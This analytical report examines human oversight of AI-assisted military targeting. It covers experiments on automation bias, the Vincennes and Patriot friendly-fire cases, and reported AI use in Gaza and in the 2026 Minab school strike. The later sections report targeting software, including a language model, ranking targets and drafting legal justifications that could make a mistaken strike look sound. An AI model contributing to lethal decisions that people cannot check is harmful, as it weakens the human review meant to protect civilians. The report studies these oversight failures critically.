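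People followed the robot mostly when they were unsure, which is sensible if its advice is informative but harmful if it is not. Those who kept their answer had rated their initial confidence at about 66 out of 100, and those who changed it at about 49. People were also more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one, and less likely to reverse "ally" than "enemy".

The robot's appearance mattered little. A life-sized humanoid in the room had no more influence than one projected on a screen. People reversed 65% of their identifications with a plain machine that displayed its verdict in a text box, compared with 68% with the animated humanoid. This is relevant to targeting software, which looks much more like the text box.

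The robot's agreement, though random, also raised people's confidence by about 16 points. Measuring how often people switch answers, as was done at West Point, misses this effect. If an analyst mistakes a tanker for a launcher and the software makes the same mistake, he will keep his answer and may become sure enough to stop checking.

Holbrook and colleagues wanted their task to create uncertainty about a grave choice. They say it does not resemble real military identification and was not particularly stressful, so the deference rates they found cannot predict how often targeting staff would defer. The rates do show how far deference can go when people have nothing to check except their own memory.

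### When people can see for themselves

An Australian experiment, which the Australian Army Research Centre dates to 2024, found almost the opposite. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues asked 81 officer cadets to act as gunners protecting a reconnaissance team. Each cadet watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds, in which a stranger appeared carrying a weapon or something harmless such as a phone. The cadet could shoot by clicking the mouse, but the orders allowed this only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some clips had labels like those of object-recognition software, and some of these labels were wrong.

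Neither correct nor wrong labels had a detectable effect on the cadets' decisions. Dobos and colleagues think the cadets were confident enough in what they saw to give the labels little weight. The experiment, with 81 people and 972 decisions, may have been too small to detect a small effect, which would matter to an army that makes thousands of such decisions.

| Study | What people could check | Effect of the advice |
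|---|---|---|
| Holbrook and colleagues | Memory of a symbol seen for 0.65 seconds | 58% to 67% reversals when the robot disagreed |
| Kahn and colleagues, cadets | A partly obscured picture and a guide | Wrong advice followed in about 8% of cases |
| Dobos and colleagues | A video of the person and the object | No detectable difference |

The percentages are not directly comparable, because the participants and tasks differed and Holbrook and colleagues counted only trials in which the robot disagreed. If they had counted all trials, the rate of reversals in their first experiment would have been about 30%. But the pattern fits the results within the studies, where people were easier to sway when they were uncertain or had harder pictures.

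This suggests the danger depends on the step of the kill chain. A wrong label on a rifle may do little harm if the gunner can watch the man take aim. An officer who approves a target because software has found a pattern in phone records has no equivalent view. His situation is more like that of the person trying to remember a symbol, even if he has much more time.

### Serving personnel

The largest recent experiment tested military personnel rather than students. In *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky reconstructed the interface of an AI system used in military targeting. They ran two experiments with a total of 2,015 Israeli personnel and found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026).

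*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes a study in which participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software. The difference was greatest when many civilians might die. The researchers found no automation bias. Shereshevsky cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations, but it counts against the common assumption that soldiers will always defer to a machine.

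Aversion to software does not show that officers would catch a machine's mistakes. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 80% of officers approve a bad strike when an analyst recommends it and 70% approve the same strike when software does. The comparison would show aversion to software, but most officers would still have approved the bad strike when software recommended it.

Other military samples didn't share this preference for human advice. At West Point, cadets changed their answers about as often for an algorithm as for an analyst. The stakes may explain the difference. Someone could later have to answer for approving a strike that may kill civilians, unlike for a perceptual task such as identifying an aircraft in a survey. The Israeli result was strongest for strikes that might kill civilians.

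Surveys of more senior officers record what they say they would trust. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 about AI for strategic decisions. He used a conjoint experiment, which varies several features of an imagined system at once to estimate how much each one matters. In related work described in the Modern War Institute's *Trust but verify*, Lushenko (2024) varied nine attributes of military AI, including its use and oversight. He concludes that service members' trust depended on a system's technical specifications, how effective they thought it was, and regulation. They were generally doubtful about working with such machines in a war against a major power.

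These survey answers can help an army decide what to explain to its officers, but they are weak evidence of whether officers catch the machine's mistakes. An officer who says he would verify everything may still accept a wrong label when he is tired.

### Training and confidence labels

No study described here trained one group to catch software errors and compared it with an untrained group. The evidence for training is the gap between the cadets and the public, which could have other causes. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) draws on accidents involving Tesla cars, airliners and air defence to recommend combining training with better design and procedures. Such case studies can show what went wrong, but not how many errors a particular training course would prevent.

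Training individuals also has limited value if their organisation tells them to trust the software too much, as Kahn and colleagues point out in the West Point paper. Practice among Patriot missile crews in 2003 also favoured the automatic settings. A person who trusts the software because they were told to may not be biased.

Telling people how well tested an adviser was affected cadets much more than the public. Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still in testing (8.5% against 4.6%). The label made almost no difference in the comparable public sample, and among all 9,000 adults it raised switching after an algorithm's advice by only 1.7 percentage points. The ratio for the cadets is more reliable than the percentages, because the paper also gives them an overall switching rate of 14% and does not explain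 why it is so much higher.

Kahn and colleagues interpret the cadets' response as well-calibrated trust. The response is right if the label is true, but in the experiment the adviser labelled well-tested was wrong as often as the other one, so cadets who relied on the label gained nothing. The result shows that future officers pay attention to claims about testing, so it is important that suppliers' claims are accurate.

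The label also described the adviser in general, while targeting software may give each target its own score. An analyst who sees "70%" needs to know whether seven in ten targets with that score are correct, and whether that still holds in bad weather or a new city. These experiments do not show how people would use such a score.

### Explanations

Explanations reduced the gap between software and human advice in the Israeli study. The abstract reports that they also led participants to evaluate the recommendations more thoughtfully. Shereshevsky says that giving participants more detail eliminated the gap.

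That is an improvement only if the recommendation is right. If software explains that a building is a command post because three known fighters visited it, an officer can check whether the visits happened and whether the building is also a clinic. But the same explanation could make a wrong recommendation more convincing, especially if the officer can't see the original reports.

According to Kahn and colleagues, a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti found that explanations that are too simple or too hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, particularly among people who know little about AI. The most effective designs encouraged users to verify the output independently. The two findings are compatible because an explanation can make people more willing to use software without making them better at detecting its errors. A useful experiment would give explanations for both right and wrong recommendations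 and measure whether approval rose for the right ones and fell for the wrong ones.

### Software that is usually right

In the aircraft and drone experiments, the advice was wrong about half the time, far more often than an armed force would knowingly accept. Frequent errors give researchers many mistakes to count, but they may also make people more careful than they would be with a reliable system.

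Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. The participants at West Point got no feedback after the practice rounds, so they had little chance to learn how bad the algorithm was. An operator in a headquarters would have a chance to learn how well a program performed. If 97% of its plans were valid, as with the best program in the DASH sprints, the operator would see about one bad plan in every 33, after a long run of good ones. Operators' trust grew even during the short DASH 3 sprint.

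So people could follow wrong advice from a reliable system more often than the 8% measured at West Point, though the total number of errors might still be smaller. If officers followed 8% of the wrong advice from a system that was wrong half the time, they would follow 4 wrong recommendations in every 100 it made. If they followed 60% of the wrong advice from a system that was wrong 3% of the time, they would follow fewer than 2 in every 100. An army would then have fewer bad strikes overall but much less reason to rely on the officer as a safeguard.

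### Deciding before seeing the advice

To reduce overreliance, Holbrook and colleagues suggest having people think through the decision for themselves before the software gives its answer, or having the software give advice only on request. They cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which similar measures reduced overreliance, but the task was planning healthy meals.

Deciding first does not stop people from being swayed by advice, since everyone in the West Point and drone experiments answered before seeing it and many still changed their answers. *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) reports the same result from a longer study, in which 62 US military cadets worked with a robot or human adviser for three months in simulated command-and-control exercises. The cadets then faced a dilemma with five options for how many soldiers and civilians to sacrifice.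 After they chose, the adviser recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians.

About 48% of the cadets changed their choice, whether the adviser was a robot (20 of 41) or a human (10 of 21). The adviser then recommended the opposite, protecting the civilians, and 28 of those 30 cadets changed again. These changes were not errors, since the dilemma had no agreed right answer. No group answered twice without advice, so some cadets might have changed their minds anyway. Still, even with a recorded first judgement and three months of familiarity, many of them were open to whatever advice came last.

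These studies cannot show whether people would have deferred more if they had not answered on their own first, because none of them included a group that saw the advice from the start. The West Point screen also showed people their first answer, which may have encouraged them to stick to it. Real software often puts the yellow box on the image before the analyst has formed a view. The Australian cadets saw labels from the start, and the labels had no detectable effect, but the cadets also had a clear view of the person they might shoot.

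Having analysts record their own answer before they see the software's would take time, and armed forces bought the software to save time. They could limit the delay by doing this for a random one in 20 targets. Comparing those targets with the rest would show how much seeing the software's answer first changes analysts' answers. To learn whether the changes were for the better, someone would have to establish afterwards what each target really was.

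## Two older accidents in which a human could have stopped the launch

In two well-documented cases, investigators later established what the target was. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. In 2003 US Army Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. Each time, people could have stopped the launch. The Vincennes crew had largely correct data and misread or ignored it, while the Patriot crews mostly believed a wrong classification.

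### Seven minutes on the Vincennes

The Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks aircraft by radar and guides the ship's missiles. On the morning of 3 July 1988, the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian fighters also used. The airliner flew for seven minutes before the Vincennes shot it down. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry, which reconstructed those minutes from the ship's data tapes and the crew's testimony. His report appears in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988).

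| Time (GMT) | Aegis data: distance in nautical miles and altitude | What the crew did or believed |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 miles, just after take-off | An operator labels the aircraft "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:49 | 40 miles, 4,000 feet | The ship begins radio warnings |
| 06:50 | 34 miles, about 6,200 feet | The identification supervisor reports a code linked to Iranian F-14 fighters |
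| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | The captain plans to fire at 20 miles; an officer says it may be an airliner |
| 06:52 | 20 miles, 10,000 feet | The captain holds fire and the warnings continue |
| 06:53 | 16 miles, about 11,200 feet | An operator soon begins reporting that the aircraft is descending |
| 06:54 | 10 miles, 12,950 feet | The ship launches two missiles |

The airliner climbed steadily until the missiles hit it at 13,500 feet, inside its assigned air corridor.

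The crew believed the airliner was a fighter mainly because of a misleading reading. Aircraft answer radio queries with a code under the identification friend or foe (IFF) system. The airliner was sending a Mode III code, which both civilian and military aircraft use. But the supervisor briefly saw a Mode II code, which only military aircraft use, on a separate readout. He had selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas, and the readout kept picking up signals from there after the airliner had flown on, because he had to move the area it covered by hand. Fogarty concluded that the code could have come from a military aircraft on the ground, since atmospheric conditions that day could have carried its signal to the ship. Aegis never attached a Mode II code to the flight. But the crew heard "F-14" over the internal circuit, and an operator added that label to the large screen.

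The reports of a descent are harder to explain. The large screens could not show altitude in real time, but a small readout at each console showed the aircraft climbing. One operator kept calling out that it was coming down, and by the end he was shouting. He may have confused altitude with range, which was falling. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which people unconsciously distort new information to fit what they already expect. The captain's adviser on air threats had the correct altitude on his console but did not check it. He testified that data "doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he knew to be reliable.

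Captain Rogers learned of the possible threat about three minutes and 40 seconds before he decided to fire, and he spent much of that time on the gunboats. One of the ship's two guns jammed at 06:50. To keep the other pointed at the boats, the ship turned so sharply at 30 knots that books and loose equipment fell in the control room. When the officer suggested that the aircraft might be an airliner, Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge it. He also waited well past the 20-mile point before firing, so he was not simply in a hurry.

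### Whether the correct altitude would have changed the decision

Fogarty found that Aegis had worked as designed, and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on it alone. Fogarty still judged that Rogers had acted prudently on what his crew told him. Two senior reviewers disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. General George Crist, who headed U.S. Central Command, thought the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it was probably not decisive. He argued that an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still attack from nine miles away, and that this one had left a military airfield, was heading for the ship and had not answered its warnings.

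The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, offers a rough comparison. Two of its crew recalled identifying the aircraft as an airliner. Its captain noted an altitude of 11,000 feet and judged the aircraft no threat to his ship, partly because of how far away it would pass. But the Sides was not fighting gunboats and the aircraft was not flying straight at it, so the comparison does not show whether the two captains decided differently because of the data they had or the danger they faced.

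Several of the crew remembered an altitude of about 7,800 feet around the time of the launch, but the Aegis tapes recorded that altitude 33 seconds after the first missile struck, when the airliner was already falling. Without the tapes, investigators would have had several witnesses agreeing that the airliner had descended before the launch, although it had not. Soldiers' answers to a survey after an exercise could be wrong in the same way, even if they are honest and consistent with each other.

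### The Patriot losses of 2003

Patriot is an air-defence system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, whereas in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), drawing on more than 35 years of work on air defence as a US Army psychologist, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works in much more crowded airspace, where it is easier to mistake a friendly aircraft for a threat, and the Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed after crews used it in the 1991 Gulf War against Iraqi Scuds, ballistic missiles that arrive too fast for a person to work through every step of an engagement.

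The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March 2003. Patriot classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, so it appeared to be attacking the battery. The rules allowed the crew to fire in self-defence. According to The Register (2004), a British summary of the accident blamed a failure of the Tornado's IFF system. It also described inexperienced American troops who relied heavily on technology and lacked equipment that could have helped them recognise the aircraft.

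After this loss, commanders wanted a second look before any launch, so batteries put their launchers on standby, which let the system stay in automatic mode without firing. On 2 April, electromagnetic interference caused the radar to show a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director, who oversaw the batteries from the battalion's control post, ordered them to bring their launchers to ready. He meant only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor homed in on Lieutenant Nathan White's F/A-18.

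The commanders had added a human check, and the director set off the launch while trying to prepare for it. An Army board recommended reprimanding the director because he had not aborted the interceptor in flight. Hawley considers this unfair because the crews did what they were trained to do. He also doubts that the launch crew knew for certain that they had hit an aircraft. The crew had little reason to abort because they believed they were shooting at a missile.

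Major General Michael Vane, who asked for Hawley's investigation, described the operators' job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The minute was a figure of speech, not a measured decision time, and operators would spend part of it working out what was happening. The F/A-18 case was worse because the director never made a separate decision to fire.

### Why the crews trusted the classification

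The crews had little practice at questioning the system. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing saying operators had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years. Some of the skills they needed to track friendly and enemy aircraft had weakened. Hawley adds that after 1991 the Army cut training, used less experienced crews and relied on rote drills. Such drills could make a crew fast at the standard procedure without teaching it when to doubt the label on the screen.

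The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance and issued a summary in January 2005. According to SpaceNews, the board found that the systems had too much autonomy and that operators should have had a larger role in choosing targets. It also found that the identification systems had performed poorly and that the military could not combine Patriot's radar data with data from other sensors. More human involvement would have done little good without better information, because an operator who saw a false missile on his only radar picture had nothing to compare it with.

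Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* reports that the panel called the problem behind the losses "not exactly a surprise". Hawley had warned about the automatic mode in a 1992 paper. But the panel also judged Patriot a "substantial success", according to MIT Technology Review. Hawley counts the two losses among 11 engagements, which suggests that crews who believed the system were usually right. The laboratory studies suggest that a good record can make people less likely to notice a system's errors.

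### Opposite failures of the same veto

Telling the Vincennes crew to trust their displays more might have saved the airliner, but the same advice would have made the Patriot crews' problem worse. Requiring a person to approve each launch does not help that person decide whether to trust the system.

Like the Patriot crews, the Vincennes crew trusted a machine when they accepted the stray IFF code, but they then rejected, or never looked at, the data that contradicted it. To catch the error, someone on the Vincennes had to read an altitude that was already on the console, while the Patriot crews needed information from outside the battery, such as another radar's picture or a radio call to the aircraft. The Army's briefing asked for better ways for air-defence controllers to talk directly to aircraft.

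*Machine Failing* (2024) examines both cases and puts more of the blame on how the military buys and develops software. That fits the IFF readout that did not follow its target and the launchers that fired as soon as they were ready. Better designs would have fixed both problems. But someone on the Vincennes would still have had to read the altitude, and better training would have made that more likely.

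### Training and doctrine in the Army and the Navy

In their 2024 comparison of Patriot and Aegis for CSET, Kahn and colleagues argue that the Army and Navy developed different practices for using similar technology. Both systems can fire automatically under set conditions. Army guidance from 2002 made this the default for Patriot, and training encouraged crews to react quickly and trust the system. The Navy had several qualified sailors help identify each aircraft, and its training material warned them that IFF equipment might fail.

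The Navy's approach also had a default that could lead to a launch. A 1991 training manual told crews to send aircraft to inspect a contact that gave no IFF reply, but to assume it was an enemy if time was short. Under that rule, even a crew trained to doubt the equipment could endanger a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF system, like the Tornado.

The comparison makes a convincing case that training and doctrine shape how people use a system. It cannot show which service's approach is safer, because it covers only a few accidents and does not compare the services' error rates.

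Kahn and colleagues say that Aegis identified Flight 655 as a civilian aircraft, whereas Crowe wrote that Aegis could not identify types of aircraft and that it supplied accurate data from which people had to work out what the aircraft was. In their CSET study, Kahn and colleagues also say that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and an operator confirmed the wrong target. Hawley describes the F/A-18's loss as an automatic launch. If both accounts are right, an operator must have approved the shot that brought down the Tornado.

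### What changed afterwards

To address the crew's mistakes, Fogarty recommended showing altitude on the Navy's large screens and making the IFF readout follow the selected aircraft. He also suggested exercises in which some target drones flew like airliners. The Secretary of Defense promised new displays and psychological testing for Aegis operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. No one faced disciplinary action. Crist had sent the air-threat adviser a private letter of censure, but the Secretary ordered him to withdraw it.

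After the F/A-18's loss, the Air Force took away the Patriot batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence. This made another mistaken launch less likely, but it also meant a ballistic missile could arrive before a crew got permission to fire. No more missiles came, so the war did not test the arrangement. According to Hawley, the Army later added further checks on decisions to fire and taught trainees to question the system's classifications. By 2017 the Army had not lengthened training much, and operators still moved to other jobs before they became fully proficient.

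### What a short trial would miss

A short trial with fresh, expert crews would leave out several of these conditions. Operators in a two-week event know that something will happen soon, whereas a Patriot crew could watch for days without seeing a threat. Ordinary staff turnover also puts people at the console who have just finished a course of rote drills, and a trial that uses only experts cannot show what happens then.

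Real danger is even harder to reproduce in an exercise, because organisers can warn a crew of a possible attack but can't make them fear for their lives. The Vincennes had the Navy's top readiness ratings when it deployed. In an exercise in the Philippines eight weeks before the accident, its crew had to distinguish attacking aircraft from ordinary air traffic. But the crew had never been in combat. By 3 July they had also been warned of a possible attack that weekend and knew that Iran had moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas.

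Short trials, and trials that restart their computers every morning, would also miss equipment faults that appear only after long continuous operation. *Machine Failing* describes an earlier Patriot accident in which the system tracked missiles less precisely after running continuously for a long time. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a correction, but they gave it low priority because they didn't expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it.

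Even in a short trial, organisers could reproduce some of the other conditions by disabling a friendly aircraft's IFF, inserting a false track or withholding another unit's radar picture, all without warning the crew. Hawley reports that during tests of later Patriot software, operators still made mistakes like those of 2003, particularly when events departed from the script.

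## AI-assisted targeting in Gaza and Iran

Israel has used AI to help choose targets in Gaza, and the United States has used it in Iran. Most public information about the people who checked those targets comes from officers and officials who spoke to journalists anonymously. The best-documented error is the American strike on a school in the Iranian town of Minab on 28 February 2026. Officials have blamed outdated intelligence that staff failed to check. They have also described overreliance on the Maven Smart System, but nobody has established whether the missiles would have hit the school without it.

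### Gospel and Lavender

Kahn and colleagues note that the Israeli military used two decision-support systems, Gospel and Lavender, in Gaza to generate targeting recommendations and search large databases of suspected combatants. According to press reports, Gospel recommends buildings as targets and Lavender recommends people. The military has publicly described Gospel as a tool that recommends targets to an analyst, who then makes his own identification. Its account of Lavender differs greatly from that of officers who say they used it.

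Most of the detail about Lavender comes from an article that the journalist Yuval Abraham published in April 2024 in the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call. He spoke to six unnamed intelligence officers, who said that Lavender scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and that early in the war it had marked up to 37,000 as suspected militants. They said the military had approved its use after staff checked a sample by hand and found it right about 90% of the time. If that rate held for all 37,000, about 3,700 people were marked by mistake.

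One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising an attack, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. That check would catch few of the errors that mattered, because a civilian who shared a militant's name, for instance, would usually be a man too. More time would have helped little if officers had only the data Lavender had already used.

The Israeli military denied this account. It said that it used no AI system to identify militants or predict who was one, that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to examine every target independently. The dispute is partly about wording, because software that cross-references intelligence can also produce a ranked list of names. The disagreement over the checks is factual, and a rule requiring independent examination does not show how thoroughly officers carried it out. Logs of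 how long each file stayed open would help settle it, but none are public.

Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that officers had only 20 seconds were "likely incorrect". They cite later reporting by Elizabeth Dwoskin of the Washington Post and attribute the way Israel used Lavender to the confidence levels that commanders were willing to accept. They make the point in a footnote and do not set out the evidence against the 20-second figure, so it remains in dispute. The figure may also be true of some officers and not of others.

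The confidence threshold determines how many mistakes reach the officer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that at a strict threshold the software lists 1,000 people, 50 of them wrongly. Commanders who want more targets lower the threshold, and the list grows to 5,000 people, 750 of them wrongly. Officers now have five times as many names to check and 15 times as many mistakes to find. Even if they check as carefully as before, more civilians will end up on the approved list.

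Abraham's sources also said that in the first weeks commanders allowed strikes expected to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. The military said it assessed the expected harm separately for each target. If the officers' account is right, people made some of the most important decisions when they chose a cutoff score and a permitted number of civilian deaths, before any name appeared on a screen. Experiments on automation bias do not test these decisions.

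### Maven in the war against Iran

American officials have spoken openly about using AI against Iran. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads U.S. Central Command, said on 11 March that AI tools helped his staff sift through large amounts of data in seconds. He also said that people made the final decisions about what to attack and when, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*. The next day, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, told a Palantir conference that Maven could generate a whole course of action, including the direction of attack. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports both men's remarks. These official statements describe what the software can do, but not how often staff rejected its proposals.

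The White House said on 8 April that U.S. forces had struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or roughly 340 a day. They struck more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours. The White House also claimed that all of the targets were legitimate military ones. If the total includes the Minab school, the claim contradicts the military's preliminary inquiry, which had found in March that the strike on the school was a mistake.

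Staff prepared the first day's target list before the war, according to people involved in the Pentagon's inquiry who spoke to Bloomberg (*Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school*, published in the Los Angeles Times, 2026). In earlier wars, staff needed hours to compile a list of proposed targets and judge how well they served the operation's aims. With Maven, much of that work took several minutes. Nobody can examine 1,000 targets one by one in that time, so any proper examination had to happen at another step.

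Pentagon policy still requires people to select every target. But Defense One (2026) argues that Maven lets targeting move faster than people can validate the steps between proposing and selecting a target. Late in the process, planners turn the target database into a war plan, and operations staff turn the plan into air tasking orders. Both groups can do their jobs correctly and still pass on a wrong entry from the database.

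### The language model inside Maven

Anthropic's language model Claude became part of Maven in late 2024, according to Klare. Users could ask the combined system to list, for example, radar stations or senior commanders and rank them by importance. After a strike, it could also review damage reports and draw up new lists. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) adds that Claude drafted a legal justification for each strike. In *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, Lyngaas (2026) cites several people familiar with U.S. operations who said that tools such as Claude flagged potential targets for commanders. The Pentagon has confirmed that it uses Maven for targeting, but these details about Claude come from the press.

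A draft legal justification could make review harder. If the database wrongly lists a building as a Revolutionary Guard facility, the model can write a logically valid argument for attacking it. A lawyer who reads the argument closely may still miss the error, because finding it would require looking at recent images of the building. There is no public evidence that this happened at Minab.

Some members of Congress seem unsure what AI did in the war. In Mehr News Agency's *US senator wants clarity on AI role in US-Israel war on Iran*, the senator says there is "no reason to believe that targeting had AI involvement at all", but that she needs to know for a fact. Her view is hard to reconcile with Stanley's earlier public statements about Maven.

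Anthropic can no longer supply the U.S. military after refusing to work on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Klare reports that OpenAI is among the companies taking over its role. Tests of Maven now may therefore involve a different language model from the one staff used in February.

### The school in Minab

Two Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the first hours of the war. Parents were hurrying there to take their children home, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). There is still no final death toll. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026). Iranian state media gave a higher toll, but reports of it differ. *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (Cohen) puts it at 168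 children and 14 adults, while Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* gives 168 as the total, most of them children.

The school building had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard naval compound. Amnesty International found from satellite images that a wall separated the school from the compound by 2016, according to Military Times. An image from 2018 shows a football pitch, play markings and brightly painted walls. The school also had its own website. These facts are well documented, and staff could have checked them in public sources.

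In March, people briefed on the preliminary inquiry told The New York Times (2026) that officers at U.S. Central Command had created the target coordinates from outdated information supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. Those people could not yet explain why nobody had double-checked the information. Other early accounts were more confused. One person told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the building was on the target list as a factory, while another mentioned an arms depot in the same area. Accounts from unnamed officials can be wrong, especially in the first weeks.

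According to the officials who spoke to Bloomberg, an intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019, about seven years before the strike. The analyst recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, so the information never reached the people choosing targets.

### Data, review and software

The UN mission concluded that the school was the intended point of impact, so the missiles probably worked as designed and the failures came earlier in the kill chain.

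| Kind of failure | What sources have reported | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The database still listed the school as a military facility | Strong: satellite images show the change, and several groups of unnamed officials describe the outdated entry |
| Review | Staff did not check the entry, and commanders bypassed warnings | Moderate: unnamed officials only, with the Pentagon's report unpublished |
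| Software | Maven recommended the site for the first day, and some staff relied on it too much | Weak for a malfunction: no published evidence of one, and Palantir denies fault |

Accounts of the review differ on what warnings people could see. Cohen's sources said that critical databases contained warnings that intelligence on possible targets was severely out of date, and that senior commanders went ahead anyway for "expediency". The officials who spoke to Bloomberg said some staff had expected Maven to flag stale information, though it was unclear why they expected this. Both accounts could be right if the warnings were in the databases but did not appear in Maven, or if the staff who relied on Maven were not the commanders who bypassed the warnings.

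The remedy depends on which of these happened. If nobody saw the warning, the software needs to display it. If a commander saw it and went ahead, a more prominent warning would not have helped much, and the military needs a rule about who may override a warning and on what evidence.

No specialist in civilian harm looked at the Minab site. These specialists map the schools, clinics and homes around a target and suggest less dangerous ways to strike. The Pentagon expanded this work after a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in 2021, but ProPublica reports that Trump administration officials sidelined the programme in 2025. Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one. The specialists' review was routine but not mandatory, and it is unclear whether it would have raised doubts about the school.

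The school was reportedly already misclassified when it was entered into Maven. Recommending it as a target was reasonable given that data, because the Revolutionary Guard's navy was a high-priority target for Central Command. Military Times puts Maven's accuracy at identifying objects at roughly 60%, which is poor, but that figure has little bearing on Minab if the error came from an old file rather than an image.

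Software can also contribute to an error if it lacks a useful check. A Palantir spokesperson said the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it. After the strike, Palantir added checks to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the checks had already caught some anomalies. Palantir could presumably have added them earlier, but nobody has shown that they would have flagged the school.

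AI's contribution to the strike has therefore not been established. In March, officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and former officials told Semafor that people were to blame. Later accounts of overreliance on Maven do not contradict them, because relying too much on software is a human error. To show that Maven made a difference, investigators would need evidence that staff compiling the list by hand would have rechecked the file. Staff might have done so with hours to do the work, but they would still have had the same wrong entry and an order to hit a very large number of targets at once.

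### What the inquiries have found

The U.S. military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been hit, an official told the Associated Press (2026). Within a week, analysts had finished the first two stages of the usual damage assessment, which indicated that the United States was responsible. Cohen's sources said that in early July commanders had still not ordered the third stage, a review of all the relevant imagery and intelligence. A U.S. official said the Pentagon's inquiry was meant to replace this stage, but one of the sources said the two could have gone ahead together.

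A general from outside Central Command reportedly submitted the inquiry's report in April. The U.S. official told Cohen that the report then needed more work because the failures went back years and involved several layers of the military. Bloomberg's sources said in September that the report had been almost complete for months. Representative Jason Crow wrote to the Defense Secretary on 13 October asking for a release date, and Bloomberg reported two days later that senior officials planned to wait until after the midterm elections. By 23 October the Pentagon had not announced a date. President Trump has said he doubts there can be a conclusive report.

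On 17 September, the UN mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that U.S. forces had carried out the strike and that it was a war crime. The mission found no evidence of military use of the school and concluded that the United States had acted "recklessly", aware of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object, according to Reuters' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. It reached a similar conclusion about a same-day strike on a sports complex in Lamerd. Central Command denies launching any strikes into that city.

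The mission found that the United States had relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the Minab site, without adequately verifying it. The American officials did not mention this intelligence in their accounts, but described an outdated record of a naval facility. If both accounts are right, staff failed to properly check either the report about the commander or the old record of the building.

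The report is not legally binding. The White House and the State Department rejected it, but in the objections Gulf News quotes, they criticize the UN Human Rights Council, which set up the mission, and do not dispute the evidence about the school.

### The hearing of September 2026

The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan group in the U.S. House of Representatives, held its hearing on AI targeting on 16 September, the day before the UN mission published its report. The witnesses included Mysyshyn, Klasing and Chapa. Oliverio reports that witnesses argued human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions, because targeting may move faster than people can verify it.

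Their argument applies even when a person approves the strike, because that person may be unable to check it, like the analyst in Airwars' fictional story. In comments to an Abu Dhabi newspaper that Klare quotes, Nilza Amaral of the London think tank Chatham House similarly warned that approval could become "a mere formality".

Minab supports part of this argument. Intelligence staff, planners and commanders all handle a target before a strike, and they did not catch the error. But the record had been wrong for years, and the military had plenty of time to correct it before there was any rush. The case therefore does not clearly show software moving faster than people can check it.

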